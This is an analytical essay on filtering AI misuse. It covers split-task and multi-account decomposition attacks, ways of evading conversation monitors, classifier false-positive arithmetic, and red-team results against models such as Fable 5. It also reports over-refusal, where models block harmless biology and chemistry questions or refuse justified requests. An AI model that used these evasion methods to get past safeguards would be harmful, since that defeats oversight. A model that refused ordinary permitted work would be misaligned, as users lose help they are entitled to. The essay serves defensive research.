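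Therefore, if time-lock puzzles exist, no general method can produce a low-compute external filter for every possible model. The theorem does not cover a provider that examines its own model's internals. Anthropic's probe, for example, reads the activations of the model it protects, so it might detect an instruction that the model has already decoded.

A milder version of the problem needs no specially built model. If a large model can read an obscure code and its small filter can't, a user can write a forbidden request in that code.

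### Harmless answers that add up

Suppose a restaurant keeps its sauce recipe secret, but its waiters will tell any guest whether the sauce contains mustard, celery or nuts, because some guests have allergies. A cook from a rival restaurant could ask about a different ingredient every evening and eventually learn most of them. Each answer would be proper, and refusing to give it would endanger guests with allergies.

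In their 2023 paper, Glukhov and colleagues call the equivalent attack on a language model a mosaic prompt. The user asks for harmless parts in separate conversations and assembles them into something harmful. Even a filter that judged every answer perfectly would allow this. The attack is not always practical, because the user has to know which parts to request and how they fit together.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, turned the idea into something they could measure. A jailbreak succeeds if the model produces a forbidden text. Here the attacker succeeds by becoming more confident of a forbidden answer, whatever texts the model produced along the way. If the attacker gave the correct answer a probability of p before the conversation and q after it, the leakage is

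q × log(q / p)

If the rival cook's confidence in the right answer rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the leakage is about 1.98 (using natural logarithms). If it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent, the leakage is only about 0.02. Confidence grows ninefold in both cases, but a cook who is 0.9 per cent sure still can't make the sauce.

To guarantee safety, a provider has to limit the expected leakage for the worst combination of attacker and questions. If it keeps each answer's leakage to at most ε, then k answers together leak at most kε, plus a term for what the connections between answers reveal. That term is zero if the answers are independent given what the attacker already believes. In that case, a provider can keep the total leakage from 100 answers to at most 1 unit by limiting each answer to 0.01 units.

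One way to limit leakage is to withhold answers at random. The model answers with a probability equal to the permitted leakage divided by the most that any single answer could leak, and otherwise returns nothing. If the worst answer leaks 1 unit and the limit is 0.01, users get an answer once in a hundred times on average, so the model is a hundredth as useful wherever the provider applies the method.

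A smarter filter might waste less, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for every filter that keeps within ε. An honest user can learn at most ε plus an extra amount, which is large only if the subject is mostly unrelated to the dangerous question or the answers would steer an attacker towards harmless conclusions. A gardener therefore loses little useful information, but a vaccine researcher whose questions overlap with a weapon maker's may lose almost all of it.

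Guaranteeing low leakage is very demanding because a provider would have to estimate the worst leakage over all the attackers and questions it wants to cover, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A filter without the guarantee might still leak little in practice. But a provider cannot guarantee low leakage of dual-use knowledge and remain fully useful to people who legitimately need that knowledge.

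The experiments in this paper are dated because they used models from 2024. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 8B, questioned a larger model that had a filter on its inputs and outputs. The researchers wanted the answers to multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, though answering such questions correctly is far from making a weapon. In biology, splitting the questions leaked 0.95 units with Mistral and 0.59 with Llama, while an established automated jailbreak leaked 0.43 and 0.28. With Mistral, the split questions triggered the filter an average of 0.34 times per attack, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak, and an attack typically consisted of six exchanges. Splitting also leaked more in chemistry, but with Mistral the difference was too small to rule out chance.

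*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that an attacker can also divide the work among different models. A strong model refuses harmful tasks, while a weak open-weight model accepts them but lacks the skill to do them. The attacker gives the difficult but harmless part to the strong model and the harmful but easy part to the weak one.

Jones and colleagues tested this on 300 tasks that called for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus each succeeded in about 3 per cent of cases or fewer alone, and in 43 per cent together. The gain was smaller when the weak model was Mistral 7B, which succeeded in 24 per cent of cases alone and 50 per cent with Opus. A language model wrote the tasks and another judged the results, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a jump from 3 to 43 per cent is hard to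 explain as a judging error. Testing each model separately therefore cannot establish that a set of models is safe, even if the strongest one never produces anything harmful.

### Watching the whole conversation

A provider could defend against misuse by keeping records of what each user has asked. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that detecting misuse requires such records. It also argues that tests should use tasks too hard for the attacker's own weak model, because otherwise they cannot measure what the provider's stronger model adds.

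Monitors now do fairly well within a single conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, took 582 harmful tasks, each already split into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless ones. A language model acted out each task as an AI agent with simulated tools. Pramod and colleagues measured how often a monitor gave a harmful transcript a higher suspicion score than a harmless one. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and a monitor that read the conversation so far scored 96 per cent. A monitor that read only the agent's current message scored 90 per cent, which suggests that many individual steps already looked suspicious, and a cleverer attacker might avoid such steps.

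The monitors were worse at finding the moment when harm began. Pramod and colleagues marked a window in each transcript, from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carried out the overall goal. When tuned to flag at most 10 per cent of harmless transcripts, the monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first alarm inside the window in only 33 to 50 per cent of harmful cases. Almost all the misplaced alarms came too early. An early alarm still stops the attack, so the error mainly burdens users who have not yet obtained anything harmful. In most cases, monitors also flagged between 28 and 48 per cent of conversations in which the agent refused the harmful request at once.

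A single model wrote all the transcripts, and the benchmark does not measure how well the monitor resists an attacker trying to evade it. Interrupting one harmless conversation in ten would also be unacceptable for a public service.

### Spreading the pieces over many accounts

Keeping a record of each account's activity does not help if an attacker spreads the work across many accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built an attack of this kind in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026). A weaker model plans a hacking exercise and gives small jobs, described as ordinary engineering, to copies of a stronger model in separate accounts. The weaker model solved 37 to 40 per cent of the difficult exercises this way, compared with none on its own with a standard set-up. A monitor that judged one conversation at a time caught this attack only a fifth as often as earlier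 attacks. *Magnet* (2026) also found that splitting tasks across sessions works on many model families, although it made no meaningful difference for some models.

Brown and colleagues also built a defence that gives every conversation a suspicion score and groups similar conversations from all accounts. When enough suspicion builds up in a group, a language model examines the conversations together. In tests with ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the defence caught 81 to 87 per cent of attacks while refusing something in 2.4 to 3.1 per cent of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75 per cent at a similar refusal rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the defence caught 66 per cent and the monitor 55 per cent, with refusals in 1.5 per cent of harmless conversations. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes a related method,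 which retrieves similar requests from other sessions before classifying a new one.

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the grouping defence, knowing fully how it worked. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter an attack across several groups and delay its discovery. Brown and colleagues improved the method in response, but write that it "does not solve" the problem.

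*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) proves that a careful attacker can defeat any method of this type. Imagine several strangers each ask a waiter about one ingredient. They may have different allergies, or they may all work for a rival restaurant and combine the answers afterwards. The waiter hears the same questions either way. An AI service is in the same position if it has no evidence of who combines its answers, and better analysis of the requests cannot supply that evidence.

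The service can still stop an attack by refusing one of the necessary pieces, but it then has to refuse honest users who want the same piece. If the attacker gets one attempt at each piece and the service can't tell the attacker's requests from honest ones, the lowest success rate it can achieve is

1 − B / D

where B is the number of honest requests it blocks and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. In one check, Sun and colleagues used 91 tasks made up of 365 pieces, with one honest request for each piece. Blocking one piece of every task stops all the attacks, and it turns away 91 of the 365 honest requests, or 25 per cent. Blocking half as many lets half the attacks succeed.

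The service does much better if honest users return through recognised accounts while attackers always use new ones. It can then distrust new accounts and stop all attacks limited to one attempt, while blocking about 0.8 per cent of honest requests. This advantage disappears once attackers can try again. Their success rate rises to 37 per cent with two attempts and 92 per cent with sixteen.

Sun and colleagues also tested eight practical defences, allowing each to block at most 1 per cent of honest requests for the same pieces and 0.5 per cent of unrelated traffic. When the kinds of task were new to the defences and many honest users wanted the same pieces, every defence that kept to these limits let at least 99 per cent of attacks succeed at the first attempt. By the second attempt, all the attacks had succeeded. In the main test, even a method with perfect information about what each request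 provides had to refuse 22 per cent of the honest requests to stop all the attacks.

One of the eight was an adaptation of Brown and colleagues' monitor, and within the limits it stopped nothing. The two papers' results differ largely because their harmless traffic differed. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among general programming and web conversations, so the pieces of an attack resembled each other more than they resembled the other traffic. Sun and colleagues surrounded each piece with honest requests for the same thing. Real traffic probably lies in between, but where cannot be determined from public data, which do not show who pools answers. The tasks were also synthetic, so the experiments are better evidence of how such defences fail than of how often they would fail in use.

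The proof covers only evidence that a service can derive from the requests and accounts it observes. It would not apply to a service that could reliably link accounts belonging to the same person, make new identities hard to obtain, or control what people do with the answers. Sun and colleagues point out that such measures have drawbacks, including reduced access.

### What an imperfect filter is worth

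A defender of AI filters can reply to these theorems that a proof that errors exist doesn't show they are common, and that imperfect filters can still be worth having, as spam filters and locks are. This reply succeeds against undecidability, because Amer and colleagues' theorem is compatible with a filter that makes one mistake in a million requests. It also works against the cryptographic results as long as nobody has shown that deployed models decode hidden puzzles.

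It is less convincing against composition, because an average over ordinary traffic gives little weight to rare requests, and an attacker can send the same rare request every time. In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, attackers who always asked the same way typically succeeded in 47 per cent of cases, while those who adjusted their approach based only on whether each request had passed or failed succeeded in 99 per cent.

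Spam filters remain useful even though spammers adapt, because a spammer needs to get many messages through and one more unwanted email does little damage. Much fraud committed with chatbots is similar, so a filter that stops most of it prevents most of the harm. But someone seeking help with a biological weapon may need to succeed only once, so a filter that stops nine attempts in ten gives little protection if that person can easily keep trying.

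Picking a lock also takes time, and a neighbour may notice. A provider can imitate this by penalizing failed attempts, for example by closing accounts, but it gains little if the attacker can open another account in a minute. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues similarly argued that providers should treat filtering as a computer security problem. Security engineers expect some attacks to get through and limit the damage with access controls and user monitoring, instead of waiting for a classifier that makes no mistakes.

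## How many legitimate users must be blocked to stop one attacker?

How many legitimate users a filter blocks for each attacker it stops depends on both its error rates and how rare attackers are. Attackers are probably very rare in a popular chatbot's traffic.

### Rare attackers

Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful (the base rate). Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. Blocking every flagged request stops 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests but also blocks about 500,000 innocent ones, or roughly 526 for every harmful request stopped.

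Bayes' rule gives the probability that a blocked request is harmful. With a base rate of b, a catch rate of c and a false-positive rate of f, it is

cb / (cb + f(1 − b))

The numerator is the share of all requests that the classifier blocks correctly, and the denominator is the share that it blocks at all. In the example, this comes to 0.0000095 / (0.0000095 + 0.00499995), or about 0.0019. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

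| Change to the example | Harmful requests stopped | Innocent requests blocked | Innocent blocks per harmful one | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 500,000 | 526 | 0.19% |
| Catch rate of 100% | 1,000 | 500,000 | 500 | 0.20% |
| False-positive rate of 0.05% | 950 | 50,000 | 53 | 1.9% |
| Base rate of 1 in 1,000 | 95,000 | 499,500 | 5 | 16% |
| Base rate of 1 in 1,000,000 | 95 | 500,000 | 5,263 | 0.02% |

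Catching every attacker would hardly change the ratio of mistaken to correct blocks. Cutting the false-positive rate by 90 per cent would help much more, but 98 per cent of blocks would still be mistakes. For half of them to be correct, the classifier could flag only about 1 innocent request in 105,000.

The base rate matters just as much, and 1 in 100,000 is an assumption. A provider can't measure the true rate directly, because it doesn't know which of the requests it allowed were harmful.

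The share of users wrongly blocked can also be much higher than the share of requests wrongly blocked. If someone sends 20 requests a day, and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of a wrongful block, that person has a 95 per cent chance of at least one within a month. In practice, wrongful blocks cluster among certain users, so a toxicologist may get many a day while a poet may never get one.

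A filter can be worth having even if nearly all its alarms are false. An airport metal detector mostly finds keys and belt buckles, and passengers put up with it because the check takes a minute and a missed bomb could kill hundreds of people.

### How alike the requests are

A provider can catch more attackers by making its classifier more cautious, but this also blocks more legitimate users. How well the classifier can separate the two groups depends on how much their requests differ.

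Statisticians measure this with the total variation distance. For every possible text, take the share of harmful requests that consist of exactly that text, and subtract the share of legitimate requests that do. Add up all the differences, ignoring minus signs, and halve the total. The result is 0 if both groups send the same texts equally often, and 1 if they never send the same text. For every filter that reads only the text,

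catch rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

Each text a filter blocks adds to its catch rate that text's share of all texts from harmful users, and adds to its false-positive rate that text's share of all texts from legitimate users. The difference between the two rates is greatest when the filter blocks exactly the texts whose harmful share is larger than their legitimate share, and it then equals the distance. Any other choice leaves out a text that would have increased the difference or includes one that reduces it.

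Suppose 80 per cent of weapon makers ask a plain question about growing a virus, and the other 20 per cent carelessly add that nobody must find out. Among vaccine researchers, 99 per cent ask the plain question and 1 per cent add the same remark, perhaps because their project is confidential. The distance between the two groups is 0.19, so a filter's catch rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most 19 percentage points. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the weapon makers must therefore block at least 76 per cent of the researchers. In this example it must block about 94 per cent, because blocking everyone who adds the remark catches only 20 per cent of the weapon makers, and the filter can catch more only by blocking people who ask the plain question.

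If the weapon makers take care to write exactly as the researchers do, the distance between the two groups falls to zero. Catching 95 per cent of the weapon makers then means blocking 95 per cent of the researchers, however good the classifier is.

### When a block is worth its cost

A provider that can't separate two groups still has to decide whether to answer them. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, given its text. Let W be the cost of wrongly blocking a legitimate request, and M the cost of answering a harmful one. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, while answering has an expected cost of p × M. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

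p / (1 − p) > W / M

The left side is the odds that the request is harmful. The provider should block the request when these odds exceed the harm from blocking a benign request divided by the harm from allowing a harmful one.

Suppose a wrong block costs a user one dollar's worth of time. If a fraudulent letter does 100 dollars of damage on average, the provider should block a letter only when the odds of fraud exceed 1 to 100. The odds that a polite reminder to confirm bank details is fraudulent are probably well below that, so the model should write it. Suppose instead that helping a weapon maker with a biology question does 100 million dollars of damage on average, counting the small chance of an epidemic. The threshold falls to odds of 1 to 100 million. Even if only one biology question in a million came from a weapon maker, a provider with no further evidence should block every biology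 question.

These figures are invented, but Anthropic's decisions about Fable 5 follow the same pattern. The model launched with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of advanced AI, but none for fraud. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. It said it extended coverage to biology as a whole because it was concerned about well-resourced malicious actors and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, the model was better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shells of viruses that deliver gene therapies. Anthropic warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. In August, it wrote that it had accepted many false positives because misuse in biology "could potentially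 be catastrophic". It also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

W is smaller with fallback than with an outright refusal, because a user whose question goes to Opus 4.8 loses only the difference between the two models' answers. The rule therefore favours blocking even more.

The rule's weakness is that nobody can measure M for biology. M is a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss, so two reasonable people's estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand and lead them to opposite decisions. M also shrinks if the attacker can get the same answer elsewhere or try again.

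W can also be large. In an exercise that Anthropic describes in Fable 5's system card, two-person teams used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. They took 16 hours to do work that expert graders estimated would take an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Withholding the model would deny researchers this help, which comes from the same ability that makes the model dangerous to release.

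### Better classifiers

Anthropic's published research gives some idea of how far engineering can lower the error rates. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They started with a constitution, a plain-language list of what to block (such as purifying restricted chemicals) and what to allow (such as explaining school chemistry). A model without refusal training then wrote questions and answers for each category. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks.

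They used the examples to train two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after each token (a word or part of a word), how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Including the list of permitted topics improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40 per cent, probably because they learned more precisely where harmful content begins.

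The first prototype of the classifiers refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Anthropic's website, more than any company could impose on its customers. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked over 95 per cent of artificial jailbreak attempts of kinds that the researchers had excluded from its training. Without classifiers, the model blocked 14 per cent of the attempts. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals. They increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

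Sharma and colleagues treat refusals in ordinary traffic as mistakes. This is reasonable because people ask about chemical weapons so rarely that almost none of the 19 conversations would have been about them. If the same rates applied to the 100 million requests in the earlier example, the filter would block about 400 innocent requests for each harmful one.

The errors were also much more common in chemistry than elsewhere. The classifiers blocked an additional 3.4 per cent of a collection of real users' chats about chemistry, about nine times the average increase. They wrongly blocked 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from school to professional level. In GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they wrongly blocked 26 per cent.

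Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues attribute the mistakes to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry. That explanation is plausible for exam questions, because a chemist can tell from the text that they are harmless. A better classifier is less likely to help a chemist whose honest question could also have come from a weapon maker.

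*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Attackers had exploited the fact that the two classifiers worked separately, for example by having the model answer in riddles that looked innocent without the question. The researchers therefore replaced both with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run.

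To save computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a lightweight filter in front of a more demanding one, as Anthropic now does for cybersecurity. Many false alarms from the first filter are acceptable, because a flagged conversation only gets a closer look. In the final design, the first filter is a probe that calculates a weighted sum of the model's activations. For one open-weight model, they estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They trained the probe on its average score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not set it off.

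| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic ran the final system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of the traffic on for further checking, and fewer than 1 in 100 of those exchanges would have ended in a refusal.

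Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent of 2025 overstates the progress in accuracy. Their version of the older design refused 0.073 per cent, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two before it. The false-positive rate also depends partly on where engineers set the threshold. In several comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier to refuse 0.1 per cent of a public collection of chats. The clearest gains are in resistance to attack and in computation, which fell by a factor of about 40 from the exchange classifier.

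If the final system caught 95 per cent of harmful requests, and 1 in 100,000 requests were harmful, it would still block about 53 innocent requests for every harmful one it blocked. Those innocent requests would probably not be a random selection. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### Fable 5's safety margin

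A rate of 0.05 per cent is possible for a classifier that looks for weapons. Fable 5's new classifiers cover much more. Anthropic also made their safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

Anthropic says the larger margin, which was meant to catch more harmful requests, also limits what jailbreaks can reach. Many jailbreaks get a user only slightly past the classifier's boundary. If the boundary is set well within the range of harmless requests, these jailbreaks unlock only answers that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic puts the bypass that led to the export controls in this category. The larger margin also blocks people who ask for those answers honestly and don't use jailbreaks.

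Anthropic says the alternative to blocking biologists was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. In the short term, the broad block was therefore better for everyone who wanted the model for something else.

At launch, the company reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. This can't be compared directly with the 0.05 per cent above, because a session may contain hundreds of requests and is counted if even one is blocked.

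Fable 5's system card gives a far lower figure. Anthropic tested the model on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5 refused 0.01 per cent of them through the API, and 0.49 per cent with the instructions that Anthropic adds on its website. Those instructions also raised the share of harmful prompts handled safely from 96.94 to 98.51 per cent, so even adding instructions involves the same trade-off between stopping harmful use and refusing harmless requests.

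The system card's figure of 0.01 per cent almost certainly leaves out the biology block. Anthropic ran the test with model switching active and counted only prompts that the system declined to engage with, so a question that Opus 4.8 answered would probably count as a success. Mythos 5, which Anthropic tested without these classifiers, refused 0.03 per cent. The classifiers block almost all biology, so the system card's figure would be visibly higher than that if it counted what they block.

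The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent. It appears to have made the classifier more accurate, since Anthropic retrained it instead of just moving the threshold. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no catch rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell whether more harmful requests now get through.

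It is also unclear what the 85 per cent refers to. In August, Anthropic applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but when it launched Fable 5.1, it applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. A student's experience could fit both descriptions, but a drug developer's fits only the second, because questions about drug development still go to a weaker model.

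Fable 5.1 also had about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Anthropic's programming tool, partly because the company now allows searches for vulnerabilities. The provider decides what its classifier should block, so it can reduce false positives without making the classifier more accurate. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic still uses a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking, and the model's cybersecurity safeguards remain more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

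### What outside testers counted

Around the time of Fable 5's launch, an outside tester gave the model 120 MMLU questions, 15 from each of eight subjects, for *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them, or 36 per cent, while Opus 4.8 answered them all.

| Subject | Questions blocked by Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
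| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Another asked which of the senses detect chemicals.

The overall block rate of 36 per cent means little because it depends on which subjects the tester chose. It would have been zero with only mathematics and philosophy questions, and 72 per cent with only the four life-science and chemistry subjects. The samples are also too small to establish the report's headline finding that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, since a difference of four questions could be chance. But the classifier blocked all 15 school biology questions, which is strong evidence that it blocked most questions of that kind. This fits Anthropic's own description.

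Professional testers had the same problem. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallback on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Evaluators for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of them. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that the model refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. There were no blocks on the computer security questions in the MMLU test, perhaps because they are about concepts and contain no code to attack.

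### How researchers measure over-refusal

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. Early tests looked for models that reacted to alarming words. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) traces this work to XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, that resemble unsafe ones. OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. It ranked 32 models by safety and by over-refusal, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean that they were identical. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

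Pattison and colleagues conclude that the trade-off appears to be structural. The correlation may instead mean that developers had mostly adjusted how cautious their models were, without making them much better at telling benign requests from harmful ones. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) found evidence of both effects in experiments on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

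The model was meant to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. Training it only on examples of refusal reduced its rate of unsafe answers on three general safety tests from 26.26 to 0.14 per cent. It also raised the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model refused from 2 to 74 per cent, which the three safety tests did not show.

A second model was then trained on pairs of prompts about the same subject, one asking for manipulation and the other for something legitimate. On new pairs, refusals of the legitimate prompts fell from 32.94 to 4.16 per cent, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.88 to 87.72 per cent. The gap between the catch rate and the false-positive rate grew from about 59 to 84 percentage points. The ceiling on this gap must be at least that high for these prompts, so the first model was far below it.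 However, these prompts all state what the user wants, and the ceiling is much lower for requests that don't.

Fixed sets of prompts also lose their value as models improve. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, propose testing each model on prompts that it handles correctly about half the time. They use a formula from educational testing, the Rasch model, in which a model of ability θ passes an item of difficulty β with probability

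1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

Two models with abilities of 4 and 5 pass an item of difficulty 0 in 98.2 and 99.3 per cent of attempts, so a tester would need very many attempts to tell them apart. On an item of difficulty 4.5, they pass 38 and 62 per cent of the time, and the difference is obvious.

Wang and colleagues first calibrate their items on nine reference models, with 40 attempts per model and item. If every item is too easy or too hard for a new model, a search program combines requests with complications until it finds prompts near that model's boundary. The method makes it easier to compare models that score close to 100 per cent on older tests. It doesn't measure how many users a product turns away, because the items are chosen for difficulty rather than for how often people ask them.

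All these tests assume that a refusal is wrong only if the request is harmless. Pattison and colleagues studied requests to break rules that don't deserve obedience, such as a journalist asking for help to get around an authoritarian government's censorship. They had a language model write 1,290 cases and discarded those in which a reasonable person could defend the rule. Across 18 model configurations, the models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests where the rule was unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. In 57.5 per cent of cases they engaged with the reason the rule shouldn't apply, so they often recognised the problem and refused anyway.

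Some of this caution may be sensible, because the cases stipulate that the rule is unjust, whereas a model in real use has only the user's word for it. The results also depend on another language model's judgment of the answers. Still, the models refused even when helping required no dangerous knowledge. A tenant who lies about an absurd rule on window boxes does little harm, so under the cost rule a model should usually help with such requests even when it can't check the story.

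### One profession in the average

Suppose virologists send 1 in every 1,000 legitimate requests, and attackers write exactly as virologists do. A filter that blocks 95 per cent of attackers' requests must also block 95 per cent of virologists' requests. If it blocks nobody else, its overall false-positive rate is 0.095 per cent. The provider could truthfully report that it allows 99.9 per cent of legitimate requests, even though virologists could hardly use the product.

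Among 100 million requests with the earlier base rate, this filter would block about 95,000 innocent requests and 950 harmful ones, or 100 innocent requests for each harmful one, compared with 526 in the first example. The ratio is lower because the filter blocks one profession almost completely and leaves everyone else alone. No classifier that reads only these texts could lower the ratio further, because the ratio reflects how many virologists there are for each attacker.

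When Vals AI counted Fable 5's refusals as failures, instead of letting Opus 4.8 answer, the model's score on the company's overall index fell from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent, so a buyer who compared only overall scores would have seen almost no difference. On the hardest part of GPQA, however, its score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent and its rank from second to ninety-fourth.

The definition of a false positive can also exclude the blocked requests of a whole profession. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive if the request falls outside what the classifier is supposed to cover. Drug design falls inside that scope, so when the system sends a legitimate drug designer's question to a weaker model, Anthropic records no error.

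Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers version 5.2, still advises against using Fable for professional biology research and drug development. It says the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a biologist can trigger a block without typing anything about biology. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that the biology classifier blocks before the model has written anything. It does the same for distillation and AI development, but not for other categories, such as cybersecurity. The company justifies charging for biology blocks by saying that biology is among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates.

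## Do safeguards stop real attackers?

A classifier's error rates are measured on fixed sets of prompts, but an attacker can choose what to send and try again after a refusal. Evidence about how well safeguards hold up against attackers comes from red teaming and from investigations of real misuse. In red teaming, experts attack a system with the provider's permission and record how far they get. Investigators learn what criminals did from records the criminals left behind or from providers that caught them.

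### Fable 5 under attack

Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used at a launch. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, they blocked every offensive hacking task in tests where nobody tried to evade them. This shows that the classifiers recognise undisguised requests, but a serious attacker would keep trying after the first block.

Anthropic then used an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns and could go back and try another approach when the safeguards blocked it. It succeeded in 5.4 per cent of cases against Fable 5 and 56.6 per cent against Opus 4.8. If runs were independent and each had the same chance of success, an attacker would need 13 runs for a better than even chance of succeeding at least once against Fable 5, and only one against Opus 4.8. Real runs are not independent, since the attacker may always fail at some tasks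 and always succeed at others. Anthropic also says that most of the tasks were simple, sometimes just encrypting files on a remote server, and that it had not seen a jailbreak succeed on more realistic tasks in the product it released.

This protection is limited because someone who can't get past Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers can still use Opus 4.8, where the automated attacker succeeded more than half the time.

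Outside testers spent much more time on the safeguards. Some of them attacked Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards around it.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for weaknesses they find | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on specific, simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
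| 10a Labs, using Opus 4.8 | 20 hours | Failed to create ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs, using Opus 4.8 and an earlier version of the safeguards | Five days | Exploited a vulnerability in Firefox |
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours | A jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities |
| UK AI Security Institute, continued | About two days | Extended the jailbreak to tasks with several steps, but completed no long attack |

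Anthropic accurately summed up these efforts as thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, but that total combines testers with very different levels of skill. One government team got further in a few hours than the bounty hunters apparently did in a thousand, though the comparison is rough because the two groups had different tasks and rules. Even so, many failed attempts by ordinary testers are weak evidence about what the best attackers could do.

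*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's models without the company's involvement in the attacks. An automated attacker tried 7,826 harmful requests, on subjects from hate speech to malware. Five AI judges from different companies reviewed every apparent success. Franco counted only the successes that at least four judges considered harmful, which excluded just over half.

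The two types of attack that Franco used on every model succeeded 2.72 per cent of the time against Fable 5, 5.76 per cent against Opus 4.8 and 8.19 per cent against Fable 5.1. The newest model did worst, but Franco tested it months later with a different attacker model, which may explain part of the difference. Both Fable models revealed almost nothing about developing exploits or ransomware. Fable 5 was weakest on misinformation and Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation. Anthropic had not announced new classifiers for either subject.

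### Measuring effort

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has worked with most of the leading developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AISI testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. Asking only whether experts can break a system would therefore not distinguish one provider from another.

The time AISI's red team needs to break a model's safeguards varies by model and by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the team's leader, compares two models released six months apart. The team broke the first in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, and needed more than seven hours for the second. For one model, the team needed about five hours to get answers in a narrow area of biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Among the latest models from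 different providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

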